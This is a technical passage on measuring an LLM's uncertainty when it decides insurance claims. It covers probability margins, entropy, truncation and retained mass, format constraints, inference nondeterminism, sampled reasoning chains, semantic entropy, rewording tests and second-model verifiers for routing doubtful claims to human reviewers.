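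With three possible answers and a fixed maximum probability, any change that makes the margin look safer always makes the entropy look less safe. For example, if the leading answer has probability 0.60 and one rival has the remaining 0.40, the probability margin is 0.20 and the entropy is 0.67 nats. If two rivals have 0.20 each, the margin rises to 0.40, which looks safer, but the entropy rises to 0.95 nats, which looks less safe. The two measures would partly cancel if added together, which is a reason not to add them without testing the result.

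Two decisions can also have the same probability margin but different logit margins. The probabilities (0.60, 0.40, 0) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) both have a probability margin of 0.20, but their logit margins are 0.41 and 0.51. The logit margin depends only on the ratio of the top two probabilities. For a given ratio, the probability margin shrinks as the other answers take a larger share of the probability.

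Normalised entropy depends on the number of answers in the list. If the water claim had the same three probabilities under the old prompt with three answers, its normalised entropy would be 0.68 instead of 0.46, though the model's output would be no more uncertain. An insurer that adds or removes an answer therefore has to reset any threshold on normalised entropy.

### What truncation does to the probabilities

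The general formula for truncation, as *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives it, divides each kept token's probability by the total of the kept ones:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{m} \ \text{ for kept tokens}, \qquad q_i = 0 \ \text{ for the rest}, \qquad m = \sum_{\text{kept}} p_i .$$

The retained mass $m$ is the total probability of the tokens that truncation keeps. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p (or nucleus) truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9.

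It may seem natural to measure how much truncation changed the probabilities, and to treat a large change as a warning. The usual measure is the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, which averages the logarithm of the ratio $q_i/p_i$ over the tokens, weighted by $q_i$. For every kept token that ratio is exactly $1/m$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{\text{kept}} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = \sum_{\text{kept}} q_i \ln\frac{1}{m} = -\ln m ,$$

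because the kept $q_i$ sum to one. In the other direction, each dropped token with a positive probability contributes $p_i \ln(p_i/0)$, so $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite however little was lost.

*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves both results for attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weight the earlier parts of a text. Those weights also come from a softmax, so the same algebra applies to output probabilities. The paper also shows that the total variation distance, the largest change truncation makes to the probability of any set of outcomes, equals the lost mass $1-m$.

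Suppose the software keeps only the top two answers to the burst-pipe claim. The retained mass is 0.97, "pay" rises from 0.60 to 0.62, "refuse" rises from 0.37 to 0.38, and the divergence is 0.03 nats. The entropy falls from 0.78 to 0.66. The logit margin is still 0.5, because rescaling divides both probabilities by the same number. It is the only signal in the first table that truncation doesn't change, provided the top two answers are kept.

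The divergence is thus the retained mass $m$ on another scale, so once the insurer has stored $m$, it learns nothing more about the claim from the divergence. Whether either number is a useful warning depends on the rule used to choose the tokens.

Under top-p truncation at 0.9, the divergence is nearly worthless as a signal for review. At least 0.9 of the probability always remains, so the divergence cannot exceed $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ nats, and within that range it can be larger for the more certain of two decisions. For the burst-pipe claim, the software keeps "pay" and "refuse", and the divergence is 0.03. For a clearer claim, with "pay" at 0.92 and the rest divided between the other two, it keeps only "pay", because that token alone reaches 0.9, and the divergence is 0.08.

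Top-k truncation has no such ceiling, because the $k$ most probable tokens can hold anywhere from $k/V$ to nearly all of the total probability, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. At $k = 1$ the divergence is $-\ln p_1$, which again depends only on the maximum probability. At large $k$ it is usually very small. *VERPO* (2026) reports how much probability the 128 most probable tokens retained during the training of a Llama model with one billion parameters. The averages ranged from 95.9% to 99.3%, and at training step 200 they ranged from 99.6% to 99.9%. Retaining 95.9% corresponds to a divergence of about 0.04 nats.

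A high retained mass also does not show which tokens are missing. In the truncated burst-pipe example, the lost 3% is the entire answer "ask for documents". *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Shen and colleagues, who studied distillation, the training of one model to imitate another model's probabilities. In tasks that required calling software tools, truncation kept 99.99% of the probability but dropped tokens that were critical to the decision.

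### Probability outside the allowed answers

A format constraint also truncates, but it can drop the most probable tokens. The lost mass can then be most of the total.

Suppose the raw probabilities for a claim are 0.190 for "pay", 0.008 for "refuse" and 0.002 for "ask for documents", with the other 0.80 on words that would begin a sentence. The constraint allows only the three answers, whose probabilities sum to 0.20. After rescaling, "pay" has probability 0.95, the probability margin is 0.91 and the entropy is 0.22 nats. The payment would pass any threshold set on these signals. Only the divergence, $-\ln 0.20 = 1.61$ nats, differs from the signals so far in indicating something unusual.

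The rescaled numbers don't determine how much probability lies outside the kept set. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* explains that adding the same constant to all the kept logits leaves these numbers unchanged but changes the probability outside the set. The insurer therefore needs the raw values to compute $m$.

Bachar and colleagues computed their signals both from the five most probable tokens and from the valid codes alone, rescaling the probabilities to sum to one each time. They do not list the retained mass itself as a signal, though a large difference between the two versions would suggest that it was low for the valid codes.

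The meaning of the outside probability depends on which tokens hold it. In the example, the 0.80 might be on "Based", the start of a sentence that would have ended in a payment anyway. Or it might be on "This", as in "This policy expired in March", in which case the three allowed answers leave out what the insurer most needs to know. The divergence is the same in both cases. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a format alone can produce a large divergence. In one of its examples, the model had to answer in JSON, a data format that begins with a brace, but most of the probability at the first token was on openings such as "Ok". The total probability of the permitted tokens was near zero at the early positions and below 0.53 at every position.

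If the retained mass is low on every claim, the prompt is at fault and the insurer should fix it, for instance by writing the beginning of the reply for the model. Once the retained mass at the answer token is usually above, say, 0.98, a claim with 0.20 is unusual and a person should review it. The reviewer should also see the most probable forbidden tokens for that claim.

The position at which the insurer measures the mass also matters. Reddy and colleagues add the divergence up over all the tokens of the reply, which works because the total divergence between the constrained and unconstrained model is the average of

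$$\sum_t -\ln m_t$$

over the replies that the constrained model would write, where $m_t$ is the retained mass at token $t$. After a forced brace and a forced field name, an allowed answer may be what the model expects next. The retained mass at the answer token is then close to 1, although the model would never have begun the reply that way by itself.

Labels of several tokens carry a worse risk because the probabilities are rescaled at each step. Suppose the allowed labels are "pay" and "refer to assessor". The raw probability of "pay" is 0.30. The raw probability of "refer" is 0.50, but nine times in ten the model would continue with "back to the customer", which is not an allowed label. The full label "refer to assessor" therefore has a raw probability of about 0.05, one sixth of that of "pay". But greedy decoding compares only the first tokens, so it chooses "refer", and the constraint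 then forces "to assessor". The insurer sends out an assessor when the model's most probable output was "refer back to the customer". The retained mass at the second token is 0.10, a divergence of 2.30 nats, which would reveal the problem. Using single-token codes as labels would avoid it.

In the example by Reddy and colleagues, the constraint also changed the answer. The model had to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ for $x$. Under the constraint it wrote 27, an intermediate result, with a probability of 0.46. When it first wrote a free draft and then filled in the format, it gave the correct answer, 14, with a probability close to 1. Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, drafting first raised the average share of answers that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%. An insurer whose claims need reasoning may want that gain. However, Bachar and colleagues found that reasoning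 before the answer inflated their models' confidence and made it less well calibrated, so drafting first can improve the decisions but make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to which ones need review.

Renaming a field in the output format can change a model's answers. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, replaced the field name "steps" with an instruction to solve the problem step by step, without changing the structure. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Le used greedy decoding, so the most probable tokens must have changed. Signals computed from their probabilities may shift too, which is a reason to recheck the threshold after renaming a field.

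*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes an alternative to rescaling, the "tail bucket", which puts all the probability outside the allowed answers into one extra category. The insurer's claim becomes (0.190, 0.008, 0.002, 0.80), with "anything else" as the fourth answer, so "pay" is clearly not the leading answer. The entropy of these four numbers is a poorer guide, because at 0.55 nats it is lower than that of the burst-pipe claim, and it would fall towards zero if nearly all the probability lay in the extra category. The retained mass should therefore have its own threshold.

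### Entropy when the list is incomplete

Computing the full entropy requires every token's probability. Suppose the interface returns only the top $k$ tokens, the last with probability $p_k$, and let $r$ be the probability that remains unseen. The returned tokens contribute a known amount. The unseen ones contribute an unknown amount $U$, but it has limits on both sides:

$$r \ln\frac{1}{p_k} \;\le\; U \;\le\; r \ln\frac{V-k}{r} .$$

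The lower limit holds because no unseen token can be more probable than the last one returned, so each has a negative logarithm of at least $\ln(1/p_k)$. The entropy reaches the upper limit when the unseen probability is spread evenly over all $V-k$ remaining tokens. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) derives the upper limit this way. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) merges the unseen tokens into a single symbol, which adds $r\ln(1/r)$ and never overstates the entropy. When $p_k$ is smaller than $r$, as it usually is with a short list, $r \ln(1/p_k)$ is the tighter lower limit.

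The following example has five returned tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and the codes A for "pay", B for "refuse" and C for "ask for documents".

| Returned token | Probability | Contribution to entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Space and "A" | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Space and "B" | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| "A" | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Space and "C" | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| "B" | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.93 | 1.05 |

The unseen probability is 0.07. It adds at least $0.07 \times \ln(1/0.02) = 0.27$ nats and at most $0.07 \times \ln(127{,}995/0.07) = 1.01$, so the full entropy is between 1.33 and 2.06. The missing 7% of the probability leaves the entropy uncertain by 0.74 nats, nearly as much as the whole entropy of the burst-pipe claim. If the values came from software that had already dropped all but 50 tokens, 45 would replace 127,995 in the formula and the upper limit on the full entropy would be 1.51. A longer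 list would narrow the range even more. With 20 tokens returned, 0.01 unseen and the last token at 0.0005, the limits would be less than 0.09 nats apart.

The shortfall may matter little on average. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the entropy of the top 20 tokens and that of the full vocabulary. But most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, and unlike the formula, a high correlation over all of them does not limit the error on a single unusual claim.

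The full entropy isn't quite the right quantity for choosing an answer, because it counts "A" with and without a space as different outcomes. Adding the variants together gives 0.58 for "pay", 0.32 for "refuse" and 0.03 for "ask for documents". Even if all the unseen 0.07 belonged to "refuse", that answer would reach only 0.39. "Pay" is therefore certain to be ahead, by between 0.19 and 0.33. This is a usable range for the margin, even though the same list left the entropy very uncertain.

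### Answers of several tokens

Sometimes the decision takes more than one token, for example when the model also writes the amount to pay. Each token has its own probability, and the insurer has to combine them. Three invented answers show how much the result depends on the method. The whole-answer figure is the product of the probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. The per-token figure is calculated from the mean of the logarithms.

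| | Refusal, 2 tokens at 0.70 and 0.99 | Document request, 12 tokens at 0.96 each | Payment notice, 11 tokens at 0.99 and one digit of the amount at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer (sum) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Per token (mean) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The payment notice is the most doubtful by the sum and the minimum. By the median it is the safest of the three, although the amount is little better than a coin toss. The document request looks more doubtful than the refusal by the sum, simply because it has twelve small chances to have gone differently, and most of those would have been harmless changes of wording. (Grouping answers by meaning, and measuring the entropy over the groups, is a way round this.)

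In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) compared these methods using FLAN-T5, an old family of Google models. A small model answered first, and the cases with the lowest scores went to a larger model, not to a person. They varied the share of cases passed on and averaged the quality of the final answers over all shares. The table gives the percentage change in that average compared with passing on cases at random. A quantile of 0.8 is the token probability that four fifths of the tokens do not exceed.

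| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Minimum | 0.4 quantile | 0.8 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +5.1 | +7.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili (questions) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.0 | −9.7 |
| WMT (French to English translation) | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 |
| IMDb (film reviews, positive or negative) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

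No method is best on every dataset, and several do worse than random selection. The TriviaQA percentages look large partly because the models answered so few of the questions that the average quality was below 0.1. The methods do not differ on the film reviews, presumably because each answer was a single token, for which every method gives the same number. MNLI is the closest to the insurer's task. It has three fixed labels, which the model wrote out as words, and the sum did worse than random selection on it. Labels with different numbers of tokens would explain this, since the sum makes a long label look doubtful regardless of the case being labelled.

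Gupta and colleagues examined how length affected which translations were passed on. The sum mostly selected long outputs, and the mean mostly selected short ones. The minimum also tended to select long outputs, as well as those with repetitions and unknown characters. The 0.8 quantile tended to select short outputs, because the model tended to become more certain as it generated more text, so short outputs contained mostly uncertain early tokens. Long translations were more often bad, with phrases repeated over and over, which helps to explain why the sum beat the mean on this task.

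They then trained a small network to combine the quantiles, the sum and the mean. It was the most consistent method, with gains of 10.4% on MNLI and 15.5% on TriviaQA. But for tasks scored by accuracy, they trained it to predict whether the larger model was right and the smaller one wrong. The insurer would have to train it to predict whether the decision was wrong, because a person may be able to correct claims that both models get wrong.

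When a reply contains an explanation and a code, the insurer can avoid the problem by scoring only the code, as the results of Baratov and colleagues also suggest. For a payment notice, it should score the digits of the amount separately from the surrounding words, using the product or the minimum of the digits' probabilities.

### Choosing among the signals

For three answers of one token each, the maximum probability, the probability margin or the entropy alone will probably serve the insurer almost as well as all three together. The insurer should also use the retained mass if a format constraint applies. None of the signals in the table below can detect a confident error. If the model gives a wrong "pay" a raw probability of 0.99, the decision will look safe on every signal.

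| Signal | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | A leading answer with little support | Whether the remaining probability belongs to one rival or to many |
| Logit margin | A close second answer, even after truncation | Every answer below the top two; probability outside the allowed answers |
| Probability margin | A close second answer | Doubt spread over many weak alternatives; probability outside the allowed answers, if rescaled |
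| Entropy | Probability spread over many answers | How close the top two are; tokens that the interface does not return |
| Normalised entropy | The same as entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1 | The same as entropy; its scale also shifts when the list of answers changes |
| Retained mass, or its negative logarithm | Probability on forbidden or dropped tokens | Doubt among the answers that remain; whether the lost tokens mattered |
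| Sum over tokens | Doubt anywhere in the answer | The difference between a doubtful answer and a long one |
| Mean over tokens | Doubt that runs through the answer | One doubtful word in a long answer; it also tends to flag short answers |
| Minimum over tokens | A single very doubtful token | Whether that token affects the decision |
| High quantile over tokens | Doubt about most of the tokens | An isolated doubtful token, such as one digit of an amount |

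## Testing whether the answer survives repetition and rewording

The signals so far come from one run of one prompt. If the insurer sends the burst-pipe claim again, perhaps reworded, and the answer changes from "pay" to "refuse", the cause may be rounding in the computation, random sampling or the new wording. Each needs its own test because the remedies differ. The insurer can remove rounding differences with better software and sampling differences by always taking the most probable token, but an answer that depends on the wording should probably go to a person.

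| Cause | Keep the same | Change | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise | Prompt, greedy choice | Time of day and server load | Largest movement of the logit margin; share of answers that change |
| Random sampling | Prompt, temperature | Random seed | For models that reason first, the share of runs ending in each answer |
| Wording | Greedy choice, every fact that matters to the claim | Paraphrase, order of options, irrelevant detail | Share of answers that change, compared with plain repetition |

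### Rounding and batch size

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A logit comes from very long sums, often in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer than three decimal digits. A different order of addition can therefore give a slightly different logit, even under greedy choice.

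*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order changes. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. The logits for the burst-pipe claim therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the changing order to parallel threads finishing unpredictably. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, and shows that a graphics processor (GPU) returns exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. If the post is right, resending a claim only while the server is quiet could miss the problem, so the insurer should test at busy times too.

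The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

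Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, varying the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. When a small reasoning model answered a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its replies diverged at some point across configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, while the standard deviation for the two models without reasoning was below 2 points.

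Those replies ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and one early difference can change everything after it. A single-token answer can change at only one point, which should leave far fewer of the insurer's claims affected.

### The margin as a bound on stability

The logit margin shows which answers numerical noise could change. Suppose that noise moves each logit by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the leading answer's logit falls by $\varepsilon$ and a rival's rises by $\varepsilon$. Writing the new logits with a prime, for any rival $j$:

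$$z_1' - z_j' \;\ge\; (z_1 - \varepsilon) - (z_j + \varepsilon) \;\ge\; (z_1 - z_2) - 2\varepsilon .$$

The last step holds because no rival has a higher logit than the second answer. If the margin is larger than $2\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is positive and the leading answer stays ahead. With a margin of $2\varepsilon$ or less, the leading answer may or may not change. The burst-pipe claim has a margin of 0.5, so its leading answer could change only if noise moved some logit by at least 0.25.

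Yuan and colleagues give an example of a reply that diverged between runs. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The difference between their logits fell from 0.125 to almost zero. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, one rounding step in the logit of "know" would explain the whole change.

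A step of that size would not change the burst-pipe decision, but it could change whether a person reviews it. Lowering the logit of "pay" by 0.125 reduces its probability from 0.60 to 0.57. With a review threshold of 0.58, the payment would go through without review in one run and be sent to a reviewer in another.

An insurer that uses an API can measure how much the margin moves from the log-probabilities it receives. It could send a few hundred claims several times each, at quiet and busy hours, and record the largest movement. If that is 0.2, any claim with a margin below 0.2 may be unstable. Larger movements could occur outside the test, so it would be sensible to set the cutoff somewhat above 0.2.

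An insurer that runs its own model can remove most of the noise, but doing so takes more time or memory. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the improved batch-independent version. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, which stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-independent software can still give different results on different types of GPU, and proposes a method that avoids this.

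Making an answer repeatable does not make it less doubtful. Repeatable software picks the same answer every time, even when the top two are almost tied in probability. The insurer should still send such a claim to a reviewer.

### Random sampling of a single-token answer

With sampling at temperature 1, two independent runs of the burst-pipe claim give the same answer with a probability equal to the sum of the squared probabilities. The chance that they differ is

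$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - (0.60^2 + 0.37^2 + 0.03^2) \approx 0.50 .$$

The insurer can calculate this from a single run, which already gives all three probabilities. Estimating them from repeated runs would be less accurate. A set of ten runs would produce six payments on average, but about one set in ten would produce fewer than four or more than eight.

Repeated sampling is useful when the provider returns no probabilities. It can also show that uncertainty is concentrated in a few cases, which an average over all cases would hide. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini repeatedly judged which of two responses was better. Across 12 questions, the rate at which its verdict flipped ranged from 0% on three to 46% on one.

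### When the model reasons first

If the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, the probability at the answer token no longer describes all of its uncertainty. That probability depends on the claim $x$ and also on the particular chain of reasoning $r$ that the model has just written. The overall probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r).$$

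Suppose the insurer samples ten chains for one claim. Six end in "pay" and four in "refuse". In each chain, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer it reaches and 0.01 to the other.

| | One chain ending in "pay" | Average over the ten chains |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "pay" | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "refuse" | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Logit margin | 4.60 | 0.40 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.06 | 0.67 |

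Each of these chains, including the four that refuse the claim, would pass a review threshold of 0.90. Nearly all the uncertainty is about which chain the model will write, which a single run can't reveal. Greedy decoding would hide this uncertainty completely by producing only one chain, though numerical noise could still lead the model to a different one.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how reasoning before answering changes the probability a model gives its chosen option. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, the MMLU questions twice, asking once for the letter alone and once for at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average probability for every model, and raised it more when the answer was wrong.

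Some of that increase could be justified, because reasoning also made the models more accurate. But when Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, calibration was worse with reasoning for all seven models. The average gap between stated probability and accuracy rose from 6 to 21 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7 to 9 for GPT-4o. Since the answers were the same, the extra confidence came from the reasoning text before them. The probability may still be of some use, however. In one of their examples, the answer after a coherent but wrong chain of reasoning had a probability of 94%, while answers after correct chains had probabilities over 99%.

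Two papers suggest that reasoning can make a model's confidence less reliable. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.186 at the first step of reasoning to 0.312 at the eighth. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning causes overconfidence in models that process images as well as text, which matters if the insurer's model processes photographs of damage.

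Sampling several chains can reveal uncertainty that a single chain doesn't show. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, two chains agree 52% of the time, so a single repeat would miss the split about half the time. Five chains would all agree only 9% of the time, but this rises to 59% if the split is 90% to 10%. Estimating the split itself takes many more chains. If six of ten chains choose payment, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 26% to 88%.

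### Semantic entropy

Counting answers is easy when each one is a code. If the model writes its decision as a sentence, "Pay the claim" and "The claim should be paid" look like different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before they compute the entropy:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
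2. Compare each answer with one member of each existing group. If each of the two sentences implies the other, the new answer joins that group; if it matches no group, it starts its own. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one sentence implied another.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to one. (The discrete version skips the token probabilities and uses the share of answers in each group.)
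4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose the ten chains above had ended in ten differently worded sentences. Counting each sentence separately would give the highest possible entropy, $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. Grouping them by meaning into six payments and four refusals would give 0.67 nats. If all ten had recommended payment in different words, grouping would reduce the entropy from 2.30 nats to 0.

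Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC for finding wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. The models were from the Llama 2 generation and gave sentence-length answers without separate reasoning, so the figures may not apply to current reasoning models.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as a full date and sometimes as only the year. The answers were consistent, but the method put them in separate groups and counted the difference as uncertainty. It could also separate "Pay the claim" from "Pay the claim within 14 days". An insurer can avoid this by asking the model for a code after its reasoning, because identical codes have the same meaning and the insurer only has to count them.

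*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses the discrete version to decide which questions to pass to a larger model, and divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples. With ten samples and three possible answers, the most even split is 4, 3 and 3, which scores only 0.47. Dividing by $\ln 3$, the logarithm of the number of possible answers, would suit the insurer better.

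### Agreement between chains in reasoning models

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares two signals, using chains sampled from three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Agreement is the share of chains that end in the most common answer. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes with its answer, averaged over those chains. The table gives AUROCs; law is one of the humanities tasks.

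| Signal | Chains | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities | Law alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

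Agreement between two chains has only two possible values, so many right and wrong answers tie. Adding stated confidence breaks some of those ties, which probably explains part of the large gain from combining the two signals. On average, using both signals with two chains worked better than using either one alone with eight.

The results were different for law, the task closest to applying an insurance policy. Stated confidence was barely better than chance, and agreement between eight chains beat the two-chain combination. Even the best signal reached only 0.68. An insurer that relied on the averages across tasks would expect too much from stated confidence.

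Del and colleagues did not test the probability of the answer token, so their results can't show whether agreement is a better signal. In one of their models, agreement was also a much weaker signal after long reasoning than after short reasoning. They suggest that a long chain may already cover and rule out alternatives that would otherwise appear only in separate samples. Each extra sample also requires another full chain of reasoning, and that computation has to be weighed against the errors it helps to find.

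### Changes of wording

To test wording, the insurer makes changes that should leave the correct decision the same:

- **Paraphrase.** "Decide what to do with this claim" becomes "Choose the right outcome for the claim below".
- **Order of the options.** The insurer rotates the codes, as it did when checking the design of the prompt.
- **Irrelevant detail.** The customer's letter now mentions that the kitchen is blue.

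A person has to check that each change is harmless. For example, adding that the family was on holiday when the pipe burst could be relevant, because some policies exclude damage to an empty home.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) studied why prompts with the same meaning give different log-probabilities. It found that models do not place such prompts close together in their internal representations, which leaves room for large differences in the output. The template around each question also contributed more to the logits than the question did. An insurer that rewords only the claims could therefore miss a larger effect from the instructions that surround them.

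A rewording test needs plain repetition as its control. Ok and colleagues sent MMLU questions to three closed models with the options in different orders, and also sent one order twice. For two of the three models, reordering changed the answer about as often as repeating the same prompt. They compared two calls at a time in both conditions, because four calls have more chances to differ than two. If 4% of the insurer's answers change when it repeats the prompt and 11% change after a paraphrase, it can attribute only about 7 percentage points to the wording.

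The bound of $2\varepsilon$ also applies to changes in wording, but rewording can move the logits far more than rounding does. When the insurer rotated the options for the burst-pipe claim, the logit of "pay" minus the logit of "refuse" fell from 0.5 to −0.3. At least one of the two logits must therefore have moved by at least 0.4, more than three times the rounding step in the example from Yuan and colleagues.

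Small margins still predict which answers will change. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested models on French inputs with small edits at two levels of intensity. It divided the originally correct answers into four equal groups by their probability margin before the edit. If the margin were irrelevant, the group with the smallest margins would contain 25% of the answers that became wrong. For Qwen3-8B, it contained 92% after light edits and 86% after heavier ones. For Qwen3-32B, the shares were 92% and 94%, and for another model they were only 73% and 63%. These are percentages of the answers that became wrong, not of all low-margin answers.

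*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports flip rates for models choosing among 20 options. It measured certainty separately, by assessing each option without regard to their order, and then shuffled the options.

| Probability of the leading option | Answers that changed with the order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 and above | 7% |

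Answers changed less often as certainty rose, but one in 14 of the most certain answers still changed. The paper also found that changes become more common with more options, so the insurer's rate should be lower with only three possible answers. A high-probability answer can still be sensitive to wording, so the insurer's test sample should include some claims where the model gave its answer a high probability.

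### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

These tests find errors that depend on accidental details of the run or the wording. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to errors of this kind, and say their method does not help when a model consistently repeats a mistake it learned from its training data. Pishehvar and colleagues also note that a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero.

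Suppose the insurer's prompt contains last year's policy, which covered slow leaks, but the current policy excludes them. The model pays every claim for a slow leak in all ten chains, with the options in any order and under every paraphrase, because every version of the prompt contains the outdated policy. A model that has learned to treat a plumber's invoice as proof of a sudden burst would be just as consistent, even with the right policy in the prompt.

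A changed answer doesn't show that the original was wrong, because the model may have been right the first time and answered incorrectly only when the question was awkwardly reworded. The change is a sign that the decision was fragile, but the reviewer still has to check the claim itself to determine which answer is correct.

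## Asking a second model

Repeating or rewording the question cannot reveal a mistake that the first model makes every time, such as treating a plumber's invoice as proof of a sudden burst. A second model trained on different text may assign a low probability to paying those claims. The insurer can use the second model as a verifier, which assesses the first model's answers, and send the claims on which they disagree to a person.

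This only helps if the two models make different mistakes. A verifier that had learned the same rule about invoices would also pay.

### What to compare

The insurer could have both models decide the claim and compare their decisions. It could also compare the probabilities they give to "pay", "refuse" and "ask for documents". Or it could put the first model's answer after the prompt and run the verifier over the whole text once. This gives the verifier's probability for each token of the answer, and the verifier doesn't have to write anything.

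These comparisons differ in compute mainly when answers are long. The verifier needs 200 passes to write 200 tokens of reasoning, but only one to read 200 existing tokens. With one-token codes and no reasoning, one pass over the prompt gives the verifier's probabilities for every code, so each comparison takes the same amount of compute.

Suppose that the first model gives the burst-pipe claim its usual 0.60 for "pay", 0.37 for "refuse" and 0.03 for "ask for documents", and that the verifier gives 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The verifier would refuse the claim, and it gives the first model's answer a probability of only 0.20. If each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, they would agree with a probability of

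$$0.60 \times 0.20 + 0.37 \times 0.75 + 0.03 \times 0.05 = 0.40 .$$

Comparing only the final answers of two models can overstate or understate how much they disagree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Models with probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) give different answers, even though their probabilities are almost the same. If the probabilities are instead (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49), the answers match, but one model is nearly certain and the other is almost undecided.

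Models from different companies usually have tokenisers with different vocabularies, so the insurer can't directly compute a KL divergence between their full next-token distributions. The models may also split "ask for documents" into different numbers of tokens, so the probabilities don't line up position by position. The insurer can avoid both problems by adding up the probabilities of each code's variants within each model, such as "A" with and without a space, and comparing only the totals for the three decisions.

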